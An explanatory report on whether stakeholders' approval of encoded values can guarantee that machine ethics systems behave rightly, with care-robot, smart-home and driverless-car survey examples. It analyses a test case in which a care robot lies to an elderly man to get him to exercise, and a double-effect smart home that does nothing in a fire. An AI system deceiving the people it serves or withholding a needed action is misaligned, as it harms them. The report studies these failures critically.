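# Can Asking Stakeholders Guarantee That a Machine Ethics System Behaves Correctly?

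## What machine ethics systems are and why their builders ask stakeholders

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy whose researchers try to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways without a person approving each decision. A machine ethics system is a computer system that works out which actions are morally acceptable as part of deciding what to do. Builders have tried the idea on care robots, driverless cars and uncrewed aircraft. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues found 49 papers describing 48 such machines.

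Anyone who builds a machine ethics system needs to know what the right behaviour is. Builders often ask the stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses, deploys, regulates or is affected by the system. They write the answers into the program, show the result to the people they asked, and treat the approved version as correct. Builders disagree about whether this procedure can guarantee correct behaviour.

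Even a missed pill can present a robot with a difficult choice. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a robot that reminds an elderly resident to take a medicine. The resident postpones the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the medicine is still in its place. It can report this at once to an off-site care worker, which is good for the resident's health but bad for the resident's independence. It can log the lapse and reset its timer, leaving the matter to a worker who reads the log several times a week. Or it can remind the resident again, which seems like a compromise, but if the resident keeps ignoring the reminders, the effect is the same as logging the lapse.

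To let a program choose among the robot's options, Ramanayake and Nallur gave it two rules: do not disobey the user's instructions, and report to the care worker if the resident acknowledged a reminder without taking the medicine. They also scored each option for its effect on the resident's autonomy, from 1 for obeying an instruction down to −1 for physically restraining the resident. Logging scores 0.5, reporting scores −0.7, and each further reminder lowers the score by another 0.1. A separate formula estimates wellbeing from how much the medicine matters and how many doses the resident has already missed. Rules, rankings and numbers like these make up the system's encoding. Elicitation means using procedures for finding out what people value or judge right (surveys, interviews, choices between cases), so that the builder does not have to choose numbers like the −0.7 alone.

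### Which machines raise the problem

Many machines have moral consequences without containing anything like an autonomy score. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. The field still uses these distinctions, and Czyszczoń (2025) has reassessed them against the European Union's AI Act. Ethical impact agents affect people for good or ill, whatever their makers intended. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, such as a cash machine that must pay out the right sum or a cockpit alarm that sounds near the ground. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about a situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans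 are the standard example, do this too and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, acknowledged that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and that one machine can belong to several kinds. A care robot with a fixed instruction to phone the care worker after every missed dose would be an implicit agent, whereas Ramanayake and Nallur's robot is an explicit one because it weighs autonomy against wellbeing each time.

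The question about stakeholders applies only to explicit agents. The makers of a cash machine, by contrast, decide the ethical questions before it leaves the factory, and they can state in a line what it should do. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, the computer scientists Dennis and Fisher (2024) observe that developers turn to explicit ethical reasoning because machines now work in settings too changeable for anyone to judge every possible action at design time. They add that these machines are not full moral agents and do not set their own standards of right and wrong, so the developer or deployer must make sure that the machines' reasoning is ethical.

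### What builders ask people for

Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial morality* (2005) divides approaches to building machine ethics systems into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. Each approach requires a different kind of answer from stakeholders.

A top-down builder programs in an ethical theory or a set of principles. Louise Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describes a system that uses a ranked list of concerns, in which killing is worse than stealing and stealing is worse than lying. To compare two plans, the program finds the gravest concern that each plan violates and the other does not. It rejects the plan with the graver violation or, if the two are equally grave, the plan with more violations. Stakeholders need to supply only the ranking, but the list can get long. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that adapting a driverless car to one region with a rule book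 would take nearly 200 rules, in several orderings, and a nationwide public consultation to draw them up.

Bottom-up systems learn from people's verdicts on example cases. In *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), ethicists look at two possible actions, say which is preferable, and name the features that make it so. One case concerns a driver who keeps drifting out of lane with nothing ahead. If the car takes control, it scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy. Leaving the driver alone reverses these scores, so the difference between taking control and not is +2 on lane-keeping and −2 on autonomy. The ethicists judge that the car should take control, and the program learns that this much gain can outweigh this much loss. It then searches for the most general rule that fits every verdict so far. Anderson and Anderson used the same method to produce a principle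 for medication reminders.

Builders of hybrid systems ask stakeholders for both rules and verdicts on cases. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot has two fixed rules, stored verdicts from a practitioner with more than ten years in care facilities, and adjustable settings for how much weight it gives to autonomy, wellbeing and avoiding risk. It may break a rule only when verdicts on similar cases support doing so and the settings permit it. A care home that values independence can increase the weight on autonomy without changing the other settings.

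Researchers don't always apply these labels the same way. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, classify GenEth as bottom-up learning, while Ramanayake and Nallur classify a later version of it as a hybrid. For this report, the label matters less than whether a stakeholder can read the result. GenEth produces a rule in words, which a neural network trained on the same verdicts would not. Charisi and colleagues also doubt that learning frees a builder from choosing a moral theory, since somebody has to decide which features of a situation the system considers. A builder who limits the system to consequences has, to some extent, already chosen a theory.

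### Why asking looks like the way out

Engineers normally check a program against a specification, a statement of what it should do. Verification means establishing that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification is the one people wanted. Formal verification uses mathematics and logic, and its most popular method is model checking. The engineer builds a model that defines every possible run of the system, and a tool checks, usually automatically, whether a stated property holds in all of them. For the care robot, the property might be that it never resets its timer after a missed dose of insulin without first alerting someone.

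All of this must start from a specification, and there may not be one for moral dilemmas. Dennis and Fisher note that people do not generally agree on the answers to many trolley problems, which are thought experiments about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. They ask how anyone could state a general property for the whole system if nobody can define the correct output for one input.

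One reply, from Anderson and Anderson, is that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is correct. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension, and that holding the machine back gives up any good it might have done. This objection seems right for the care robot. If its makers forbid it to choose, the missed dose goes unreported, which is one of the options in dispute.

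Elicitation instead replaces a question that philosophers have not settled with one that a survey can at least address: what do the people here value, and in what order? In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems wrote that the best way to decide which rules a robot should follow is to ask patients, families, caregivers and health professionals. They then asked readers what a robot may do when Annie, an elderly woman living at home, refuses her medicine. They said that if the answers varied widely, each user might have to tune the robot before deployment. Charisi and colleagues similarly suggest letting users of care robots set their own privacy preference or pick from a few presets, though they worry that many people would keep the default.

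Researchers still consult stakeholders about care robots. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports interviews with residents, relatives, care staff and others. Every group ranked residents' autonomy above care. "It should motivate but not decide," one relative said of a robot that fetches people for therapy. The ranking was less firm when safety came up, because some residents cannot judge danger for themselves. The caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) raised dignity and human contact, and asked who would be responsible if a robot delivered the wrong medication.

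### The sign-off claim

Dennis describes an ethical reasoner as a function,

ER : (L × EE × A) → P(A).

A machine ethics system takes a description of the situation in a formal language L, an encoding from the set EE, and the available actions A, and returns the actions in A that it recommends or allows. Because the encoding is a separate input, a builder can translate it into ordinary words and show it to the people whose values it is supposed to contain. The sign-off is their approval of the encoding as a true statement of those values.

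In the strongest version of the argument, stakeholders have read an explicit encoding and agreed that it states what they value, and the program is assumed to follow that encoding in every situation. The program therefore always does what the stakeholders value. When a dilemma has no agreed answer, a tester has no further fact about the right output to consult, so the stakeholders' values are the only standard available, and the system meets it. Dennis and Fisher call such a system "correct by construction", and Dennis asks in the earlier talk, "So what is there to prove?" On this view, any additional verification is unnecessary.

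There are good reasons to encode values explicitly and to ask stakeholders what those values should be. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues that the explicit encoding used in top-down design makes a machine's behaviour easier to predict and its decisions easier to scrutinise. Ramanayake and Nallur point out that imposing a majority's values on a group with a different ethos can itself be wrong, which suggests that the people in a care home have a better claim to set its robot's priorities than a distant engineer has. Dennis and Fisher nevertheless argue against the claim that stakeholders' approval guarantees correct behaviour, using the example of a smart home whose plainly stated values kept it from evacuating people in a fire.

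### Three meanings of "correct"

Much of the claim's appeal comes from using "correct" in several senses. A *correct implementation* is a program that does what its encoding prescribes. A *faithful encoding* captures what the stakeholders value. *Right behaviour* is morally right, regardless of what anyone said when asked.

The care robot's second rule is to report any resident who acknowledges a reminder but skips the dose. The practitioner whose verdicts fill the robot's case store did not want a report every time. For a low-impact medicine such as a painkiller, the practitioner advised only logging the missed dose, both when the resident had missed no earlier doses and when they had missed two. The rule therefore misrepresents the practitioner's values. Debugging would not reveal this, because a robot that always reported such residents would be implementing the rule correctly.

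Now suppose the builders repair the encoding, and this time they ask the resident's children and the care staff, who all want to hear about every missed pill. The builders encode that rule, and everyone they consulted signs off on it. The resident, who is lucid, has stopped taking her painkiller because it makes her drowsy. She doesn't want anyone told, and the robot tells her children and the staff anyway. It has correctly followed a faithful encoding of the rule, but whether it has treated her rightly is still an open question.

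In a milder case from the simulation itself, a robot with moderate settings faced a resident who had already missed two doses of a low-impact medicine. The stored verdicts favoured logging, but the robot's settings ruled that out as too harmful to wellbeing. The fixed rule favoured phoning the care worker, but both the stored verdicts and the settings ruled that out. So the robot, which had not malfunctioned, kept asking the resident to take the medicine. Ramanayake and Nallur had two ethicists rate the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5. One gave this a 2, which the researchers report as a judgement that it was unacceptable. Yet both gave a 3 to a version that put more weight on autonomy and behaved the same way in the same case. The ethicists had been told to take each robot's character into account, so their ratings don't measure only whether the behaviour was right.

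Verification addresses the first meaning of "correct" and validation the second. Dennis and Fisher, for example, verified that a robot's decision-making program followed its ethical preferences, but they say explicitly that they did not validate whether those preferences matched stakeholders' values. Neither technique was designed to settle whether a system is correct in the third sense, which is a question for moral argument.

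### Guarantee and evidence

A guarantee covers every case the system may meet, so a single counterexample defeats it. The sign-off claim has to meet this demanding standard because it concludes that no further checking is needed. Ramanayake and Nallur varied the importance of the medicine and the number of missed doses, which gave them six cases. A real home adds visitors, dementia, side effects and dropped pills. Stakeholders who approve an encoding have usually thought about a handful of situations, but their approval would have to cover all the others too.

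Evidence can be useful without guaranteeing correct behaviour. Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles by putting 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists, who agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88 per cent. That figure is slightly inflated because 60 per cent of the questions came from cases the system had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, the rate is 95 out of 112, or about 85 per cent. Still, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system on every question. This is a decent reason to trust a medication reminder more than one would have before the test, although ethicists thought the system had chosen wrongly in 17 answers.

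*Ethics in conversation* (2023) gives stakeholders' views this more modest role. It builds an assurance case for Dora, a voice agent that talks to patients. The case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using Dora is ethically acceptable. The evidence includes what stakeholders say, even when it counts against the system. For instance, Dora may nudge patients' behaviour, and clinicians may have little chance to consent to its use because healthcare providers make that decision for them.

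## Approved values that produce the wrong action

Dennis and Fisher base their counterexample on a smart home that controls its own lights and can evacuate the people inside. In its encoding, having the lights on is slightly bad, because it uses resources, and people being safe is very good. The developers expected that in a fire at night the house would turn on the lights, so that people could see their way out, and evacuate them, but the house would not evacuate them. The program was following its encoding, and few people would disagree with either value. The problem came from combining those values with the principle of double effect, the moral theory the developers were using.

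### The principle of double effect

Philosophers use the doctrine of double effect to judge acts that have both good and bad effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits Thomas Aquinas with introducing the principle in a discussion of self-defence. Aquinas argued that someone may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own life and use no more force than they need. Later Catholic writers set out four conditions for permitting an act with both kinds of effect. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be great enough to justify allowing the bad.

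The condition about means separates cases that look alike if one counts only results. Suppose two bombers each kill the same number of civilians. One attacks a military target and foresees the deaths, while the other kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. Defenders of the principle say the first attack may be permissible but the second is not, because the second bomber uses the deaths as a means.

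In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) wrote the principle as logical formulas that a program can check. HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) is a software library that works out which actions a moral principle permits, given a model of the situation. It can also apply other principles to the same model, such as utilitarianism, which permits only the action with the highest total value.

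One of HERA's test cases is a care robot that wants Mr Smith, an elderly man, to exercise. The robot lies to him, saying that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The false belief this gives him scores −1. It motivates him to exercise and he becomes healthy, which scores +5. Utilitarianism permits the lie, but double effect forbids it because the false belief is the means to his health.

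*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) builds HERA into a larger program called Juno, which can run a smart home. Juno takes in information about its surroundings, adjusts its model to fit the context (such as night or a fire), and uses HERA to determine which actions are permissible. It then carries out one of them, or does nothing if there are none.

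### The model of the house

Dennis and Fisher print a simplified model of the smart home, which has seven parts:

- The *actions* are turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation.
- The *background* is whatever is already true, in this case that there is a fire.
- The *consequences* are the lights being on, people being able to see, people leaving, people being safe, and danger in the house.
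- The *mechanisms* are rules that settle whether each consequence happens. The lights are on if the house turns them on. People can see if the lights are on or there is daylight. They leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see. They are safe if they leave or if there is no danger.
- The *utilities* are numbers for how good or bad things are: −1 for the lights being on and +10 for people being safe.
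- The *intentions* link each action to what it is for. Turning on the lights is meant to result in the lights being on, and an evacuation attempt is meant to result in people leaving.
- The *interpretations* are the options open to the house, each combined with the background facts.

HERA also uses a but-for test to decide whether one thing causes another. Under this test, x causes y if both are true and y would be false if x were false. To test a consequence x, the program deletes the mechanism that produces x, sets x to false, and evaluates the remaining mechanisms to see whether y is still true.

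Dennis and Fisher's version of double effect then has five conditions. Writing u for utility, an action is permissible only if it meets all of them:

1. *Acceptable act.* The action itself has u ≥ 0.
2. *No bad aim.* Every consequence that the action is intended to have has u ≥ 0.
3. *A good aim.* At least one intended consequence has u > 0.
4. *No bad means.* No consequence with u < 0 causes a consequence with u > 0.
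5. *Positive balance.* The utilities of all the consequences that occur add up to more than 0.

### Four options in a fire

Calculating a verdict from the printed model requires a few added assumptions. Daylight appears in one of the mechanisms but not among the background facts, so a reader has to add it and set it to false. The model also has no mechanism for danger, although the definitions require one for every consequence. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) gives a fuller list, in which fire causes danger. If danger were false instead, everyone in the burning house would count as safe and doing nothing would score +10.

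The definitions also allow only one action at a time, yet Dennis and Fisher say the house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The natural solution is to treat "both" as a single action with the intentions of each part. Finally, anything without a listed utility has to count as 0. These assumptions give the following results for each option.

| Option | Result | Total | Conditions it fails |
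|---|---|---|---|
| Lights only | People can see, but nobody leaves | −1 | No bad aim, a good aim, positive balance |
| Evacuation only | Nobody can see, so nobody leaves | 0 | A good aim, positive balance |
| Both | People see, leave and are safe | +9 | No bad aim, a good aim, no bad means |
| Neither | People stay in a burning house | 0 | A good aim, positive balance |

Doing both is the only option that saves anyone, and it has the highest total, but it fails the condition on means. Under the but-for test, if the lights are off and it is dark, people cannot see to leave, and they are not safe because there is danger in the house. So the lights being on (−1) causes people to be safe (+10), and the principle forbids using something bad to bring about something good.

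The size of the numbers makes no difference. The developers could raise the value of safety to a million, or cut the penalty for the lights to a thousandth, and the house would still not evacuate. The lie to Mr Smith has the same structure, with a small negative number at the start of a chain that leads to a large positive one.

HERA therefore permits none of the options, and Juno defaults to doing nothing. Doing nothing is also impermissible under Dennis and Fisher's conditions, while Lindner and colleagues place it outside the principle's scope because it causes nothing in their models. In both cases, the house leaves people in the fire without any finding that this is the best choice, or even an acceptable one.

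### Other faults in the printed model

Dennis and Fisher attribute the problem to the condition on means, but the combined act also fails the conditions that forbid a bad aim and require a good one. Turning on the lights is intended to result in the lights being on, which has a utility of −1, so this aim is bad. Evacuation is intended to result in people leaving, which has no listed utility, so it doesn't supply a good aim. Applying the two conditions to the combined act as a whole doesn't help, because one intended consequence has negative utility and the other has zero.

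The developers could easily repair both faults by stating that the evacuation is intended to make people safe and that turning on the lights is intended to let people see. The combined act would then fail only the condition on means, as Dennis and Fisher's explanation requires.

Two of the printed formulas also differ from their descriptions in the text. The text allows an intended consequence to have a utility of zero, but the formula requires more than zero. Lindner and colleagues' original formula allows zero, so Dennis and Fisher probably meant what the text says. The text's condition on means bars bad causes of good consequences, but the formula also bars bad causes of neutral ones. Taken literally, the formulas would forbid turning on a light to see by on an ordinary evening, because being able to see has no listed value.

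These gaps may come from shortening the example for print. Dennis and Fisher say that the full model is in their public code repository, the MCAPL Project's *mcapl/mcapl*, and it may differ from the printed one. The condition on means blocks the evacuation even after everything else is repaired, so the main point still holds. The gaps also show how hard it is to check an encoding by reading it, even when it is shorter than a page and specialists prepared it for publication.

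### Moving the cost of the lights

Dennis and Fisher published the example partly because the developers of Juno could not agree on how to resolve it. They now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further effect of the lights being on, instead of giving the lights themselves a negative value.

The repair gives the lights being on a utility of 0 and adds a consequence of the lights, electricity use, with a utility of −1. The but-for test sets electricity use to false and leaves everything else unchanged. The lights are still on, so people can still see, leave and reach safety. Electricity use is therefore a side effect rather than a means, and the combined act still totals +9. The repair also removes the bad aim, because the lights being on is now neutral. The house will evacuate people as long as the developers also give it a good aim, for instance by making safety an intended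 consequence.

The repair works for the lights, but a negative utility on any other step of the escape would cause the same failure. Dennis's fuller list gives people leaving the house a utility of −1. Leaving is how people become safe, so this value would block an evacuation even in daylight. The 2021 version of Juno avoids the problem by setting the utility of leaving to zero when there is a fire. Somebody had to think of that exception, and would have to think of another for every other step with a negative utility.

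More seriously, the same repair would excuse the lie to Mr Smith. If his false belief is given a utility of 0, and a further effect, that the robot has wronged him, is given a utility of −1, the wrong becomes a side effect, because Mr Smith would still become healthy without it as long as he held the false belief. The total is still +4, so double effect permits the lie. Most people would think it reasonable to separate electricity use from the lights, but a cheat to separate the wrong from the deception. The five conditions don't distinguish these cases, because they apply only after someone has decided which effects get which utilities.

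Philosophers have a similar difficulty, called the problem of closeness. It is often hard to say whether a harm is part of the agent's means or only a side effect, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged. So the developers' disagreement does not necessarily mean they were careless.

Another possible repair, closer to the original doctrine, is to apply HERA's condition only to harms above some level of seriousness. The traditional principle concerns grave harms, such as causing someone's death. Surgeons may amputate a limb to save a life, and dentists may cause pain to find out which tooth is damaged, although both use a harm as a means. HERA's condition applies to anything with a negative number, including an electricity bill. Restricting it to more serious harms would let the house turn on its lights, but the developers would have to decide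 how serious a false belief is. In HERA's model of the lie, a false belief scores −1, the same as the lights.

### What the failure proves

The smart home example shows that approving values and a principle does not guarantee the right action when nobody has worked out what they do together. A stakeholder could read every line of the encoding and agree with it, since light does cost electricity, people's safety is far more important, and a good end does not justify a bad means. Someone who had seen the principle stop a robot from lying to an old man might be especially willing to approve it, but would still be horrified by what the house does in a fire.

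A defender of sign-off could correctly reply that the stakeholders should not have approved the encoding, because it was not faithful to what they valued. But if people can sincerely approve an unfaithful encoding, their approval does not guarantee that the encoding is faithful.

Dennis and Fisher did not ask any stakeholders to approve the model. They argue that many people might have missed the problem, particularly those not trained to trace the logical consequences of such systems, but they did not measure how many. A single counterexample doesn't depend on a survey, but it doesn't show how often sign-off fails in practice.

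There is some evidence that expertise is not enough to prevent the mistake. Dennis and Fisher admit that they "had not fully grasped the conditions" of double effect, even though they had contributed to an earlier poster that stated the condition on means and applied it to a different problem. In that poster, *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), a mother in a smart home has not yet wrapped her Christmas presents, and a video game would keep her child quiet but is bad for the child. Under double effect, the house should do nothing, because turning on the game would use something bad to obtain something good.

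The Christmas example also shows that the same facts can lead to different actions depending on the choice of principle. Under utilitarianism, the house should turn on the game, because the mother will then watch her favourite television programme, which has a higher utility than wrapping presents. Under a principle taken from Immanuel Kant, that one must never treat a person merely as a means, the house should also remind the mother about the presents, since the child will benefit from the wrapping. Stakeholders who approved only a list of values would have left the decision to whoever picked the principle.

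Even small differences in how a value is written down can change the outcome. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues' 2021 examples express the drawback of lighting in two ways, as +1 for the lights being off and as −1 for electricity consumed. Dennis and Fisher's printed model uses −1 for the lights being on. In ordinary language, all three mean that lighting has a small drawback. The choice doesn't affect a utilitarian house, because turning on the lights and evacuating scores highest under every version. A double-effect house, with its aims repaired, may do both under the two 2021 versions but not under the printed one. A stakeholder who approves a plain-language summary cannot tell which version is in the program.

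### Asking about cases

Asking people about specific situations could have exposed the smart home's error. If the developers had asked "Should the house evacuate when there is a fire at night?", practically everyone would have said yes. The developers could then have run the program on that situation and seen that its output was different. HERA also reports which conditions an action violates, so they could have found the cause quickly.

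To approve a principle responsibly, a person has to work out what it implies in situations they may never have imagined. Judging a case only requires them to consider the situation in front of them, and the computer can work out what the principle implies. Some builders therefore begin with cases, as Anderson and Anderson did for GenEth. The procedure on the website Machine Ethics starts from cases where people generally agree on the preferable action.

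Someone still has to pick the right cases to test. Suppose the developers had repaired the house's aims and tested it in a daytime fire. People could see without the lights, so evacuation alone would make them safe. Evacuation would total +10 and meet all five conditions, so the house would pass the test. It would still fail in a fire after dark, when people need the lights to see.

Listing every case soon becomes impractical. The 2021 smart home uses six yes-or-no facts: whether it is daytime, whether people are awake, whether there is a fire, whether the children are noisy, whether a parent wants to watch television, and whether a parent wants to wrap presents. These make 64 combinations. Twenty such facts would make 1,048,576, and a person who judged one a minute would need about two years without sleep. These counts leave out the order in which things happen.

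Answering one general question, such as "Should the house always evacuate in a fire?", can settle many cases at once, in this example half of the 64 combinations. Dennis and Fisher tried to check that a property of this kind held whatever the time of day or other background facts, and the 2021 team proved that it held for the utilitarian and Kantian versions of the house. But a general answer can be wrong about cases that nobody considered. If the fire is in the corridor outside a flat, leaving may be more dangerous than staying. The printed model doesn't include the fire's location, so checking every combination of its facts would not reveal this problem. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a human has to supply HERA's causal models, and the agent cannot revise them when it meets new information or a new environment. Anything the modeller leaves out therefore stays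 missing until a person notices.

Tracing the consequences is also harder when a machine plans several steps ahead. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, give the example of a plan that lights a room with both an electric light and a candle. Removing either one leaves the room lit, so neither seems necessary. Only removing both shows that the plan depends on lighting the room. A checker therefore has to consider combinations, and ten sources of light have 1,023. A single combination can show that a harm is a means to the goal, but proving that a plan is permissible requires ruling them all out. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel proved that this problem is co-NP-complete, which roughly means that no known general method stays fast as plans get longer. People reviewing an encoding before they approve it are unlikely to check all the combinations in their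 heads.

Judging cases works well for the fire because the answer is obvious. It would help less with the video game, where parents might reasonably disagree about whether a quiet hour is worth more screen time. Builders turn to stakeholders in large part because of difficult choices like this.

### Would better requirements work be enough?

An engineer might object that the smart home shows only that its developers did a poor job of establishing what people wanted. Good requirements work, in which engineers find out what a system must do, would cover specific situations as well as a list of values. The engineers would ask what people expect in a fire at night, for example, and compare the answers with what the model recommends. This objection is largely right for a house with a fixed encoding, and such a comparison would have caught this fault.

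However, working through situations and comparing the results is a further check, so an engineer who insists on it agrees with Dennis and Fisher that stakeholders' approval of the values was not enough.

Dennis and Fisher instead reply that rigorous requirements work is not always possible. Developers may want a system to learn its users' values after deployment and adapt to them. For example, it might learn an order of priorities or a set of rules from what its users do and store them in a readable form. Nobody could have approved these priorities or rules before the system was installed, because they did not exist yet.

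In one of the 2021 smart home's example contexts, being awake at night has a utility of −1. Suppose that, after the developers have moved the cost of the lights and everyone has approved the result, a house learns this value from residents who dislike being disturbed. Suppose its model also includes the fact that people must be awake to leave. In a fire at night, waking people up is now a bad means to a good end, so double effect blocks the evacuation again. The residents' preference is reasonable, but the fault appears months after the requirements work ended, possibly without any developer seeing the new value.

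This reply applies only to systems that change after deployment. A builder could avoid the problem by freezing the encoding, or by sending every change back for approval. But a frozen encoding can become outdated as people's values and circumstances change. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues expect that users will want to update their systems, for instance when their attitude to children's screen time changes. They think trial and error may be good enough for some of these changes, but not where safety is involved. They add that the law and the wider society may impose limits whatever the user prefers.

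For systems that learn, Dennis and Fisher suggest that the machine should recheck its ethics against a set of standard scenarios and raise a flag if its users' preferences seem to conflict with "standard ethics". A house that had learned not to wake people would then fail a scenario with a fire at night, and someone could correct it before a real fire. This seems a sensible precaution, but it also means that the users' approval is no longer the final test, since somebody else has to choose the scenarios and decide what the house should do in them.

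## How the form of a question changes the moral answer

The people who write scenarios for a machine ethics system choose the wording and the answers people can give. These choices can change the results enough that a builder would make a different machine. The clearest evidence concerns driverless cars, because several research teams have put similar dilemmas to the public in different forms.

### The Moral Machine

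The Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) includes one scene in which staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

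The site fills each group with one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session has 13 scenes. One is completely random, and the other 12 compare groups that differ in age, sex, fitness, social status, species or number, with two scenes for each difference. The site also randomises which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible scenes, far too many for an ordinary survey, but the site went viral and the researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

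The strength of preference on each of the nine attributes is the probability that visitors spared characters with one version of it (the young, say) minus the probability that they spared characters with the other (the old), averaged over everything else in the scenes. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the worldwide figures. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets (0.58), more lives over fewer (0.51) and the young over the old (0.49). Law-abiding pedestrians and people of higher status each had an advantage of 0.35. Preferences were weaker for fit people over unfit (0.16), women over men (0.12), pedestrians over passengers (0.10) and staying on course over swerving (0.06).

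These figures are easy to misread because they are differences between two probabilities. In the scenes about age, the visitor always spares either the younger group or the older one, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and a difference of 0.49 means that visitors spared the younger group about 75 per cent of the time. In the scenes about sex, they spared women only 56 per cent of the time.

Preferences also varied between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine figures were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence. People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young.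 Those in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women and the fit. All three clusters had about the same moderate preference for sparing pedestrians who obey the law.

The respondents selected themselves by visiting the site. Most of those who completed an optional survey were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. The researchers still warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

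Awad and colleagues nevertheless hoped that communities could decide what is right and then make machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences", which is close to the sign-off claim. Some of the team also helped build a voting system on the website's data. Reweighting the answers can correct for an unrepresentative sample, but even a representative sample would have had only two options in each scene.

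### Adding an option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine gave visitors no option to say that a car should ignore the victims' sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this was why people seemed to want cars that discriminate. Their main study had 2,352 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom, roughly matched to each population by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants answered a general question about each attribute instead of judging crash scenes. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned 1,129 of them to choose between two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

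One group could choose only between saving men and saving women, and 87.7 per cent chose women. A second group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9 per cent did. When the choice was between children and elderly people, 96.1 per cent of the first group chose to save the children. In the second group, 77.3 per cent chose equal treatment, 22.2 per cent chose the children and 0.5 per cent chose the elderly people.

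The third option didn't mention killing, so some people may have chosen it because they imagined that nobody would die. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent). A smaller majority, 61.1 per cent, wanted it to ignore age. But 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who obey the law.

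One result suggests that participants understood the equal treatment option differently. In the first study, 39.7 per cent chose it when the question was whether to save more people or fewer. Perhaps they thought a group of five should have no better chance than one person, though many people would say that treating lives equally is why a car should save the five. With the second wording, the figure fell to 17.9 per cent.

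### What the original team's reply answers

Awad and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), pointed out that visitors to the Moral Machine could have ignored any attribute they thought irrelevant. Someone who wanted cars to ignore age could have decided every scene on another basis, such as always keeping the car on course. If millions of people had done this, the results would have shown no effect of age.

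This is true, but it makes the size of the effects harder to explain. Suppose the visitors had held the same views as Bigman and Gray's participants and had acted on them. The 77.3 per cent who wanted equal treatment would have spared young and old equally often, so the effect of age could have been at most 0.222 − 0.005, or about 0.22. The actual effect was 0.49. The effect of sex could have been at most about 0.02, but it was 0.12. Using the percentages from the second study raises these limits to about 0.39 and 0.07, which are still below the actual effects.

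Either the visitors held different views, or many people who choose equality when it is an option will use age and sex when it isn't. The answers to Bigman and Gray's two-option questions make the second explanation plausible. Participants could have picked at random if they had no view about sex, which would have produced a roughly even split, but they overwhelmingly saved women. The Moral Machine's creators are therefore right that it did not make discrimination unavoidable, but its data do not show that visitors would approve of a car that discriminates.

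The team's objection about wording is stronger. They note that one could just as accurately say that a car that treats people equally will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. On half the questions, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points between Bigman and Gray's first and second studies, though some of the drop may have come from the second study's different online panel, which had no British participants. Still, the objection casts serious doubt on the 77.3 per cent figure for age. It gives less support to the original findings, because most people wanted the car to ignore age even when the option mentioned killing, although neither team tested the harshest wording.

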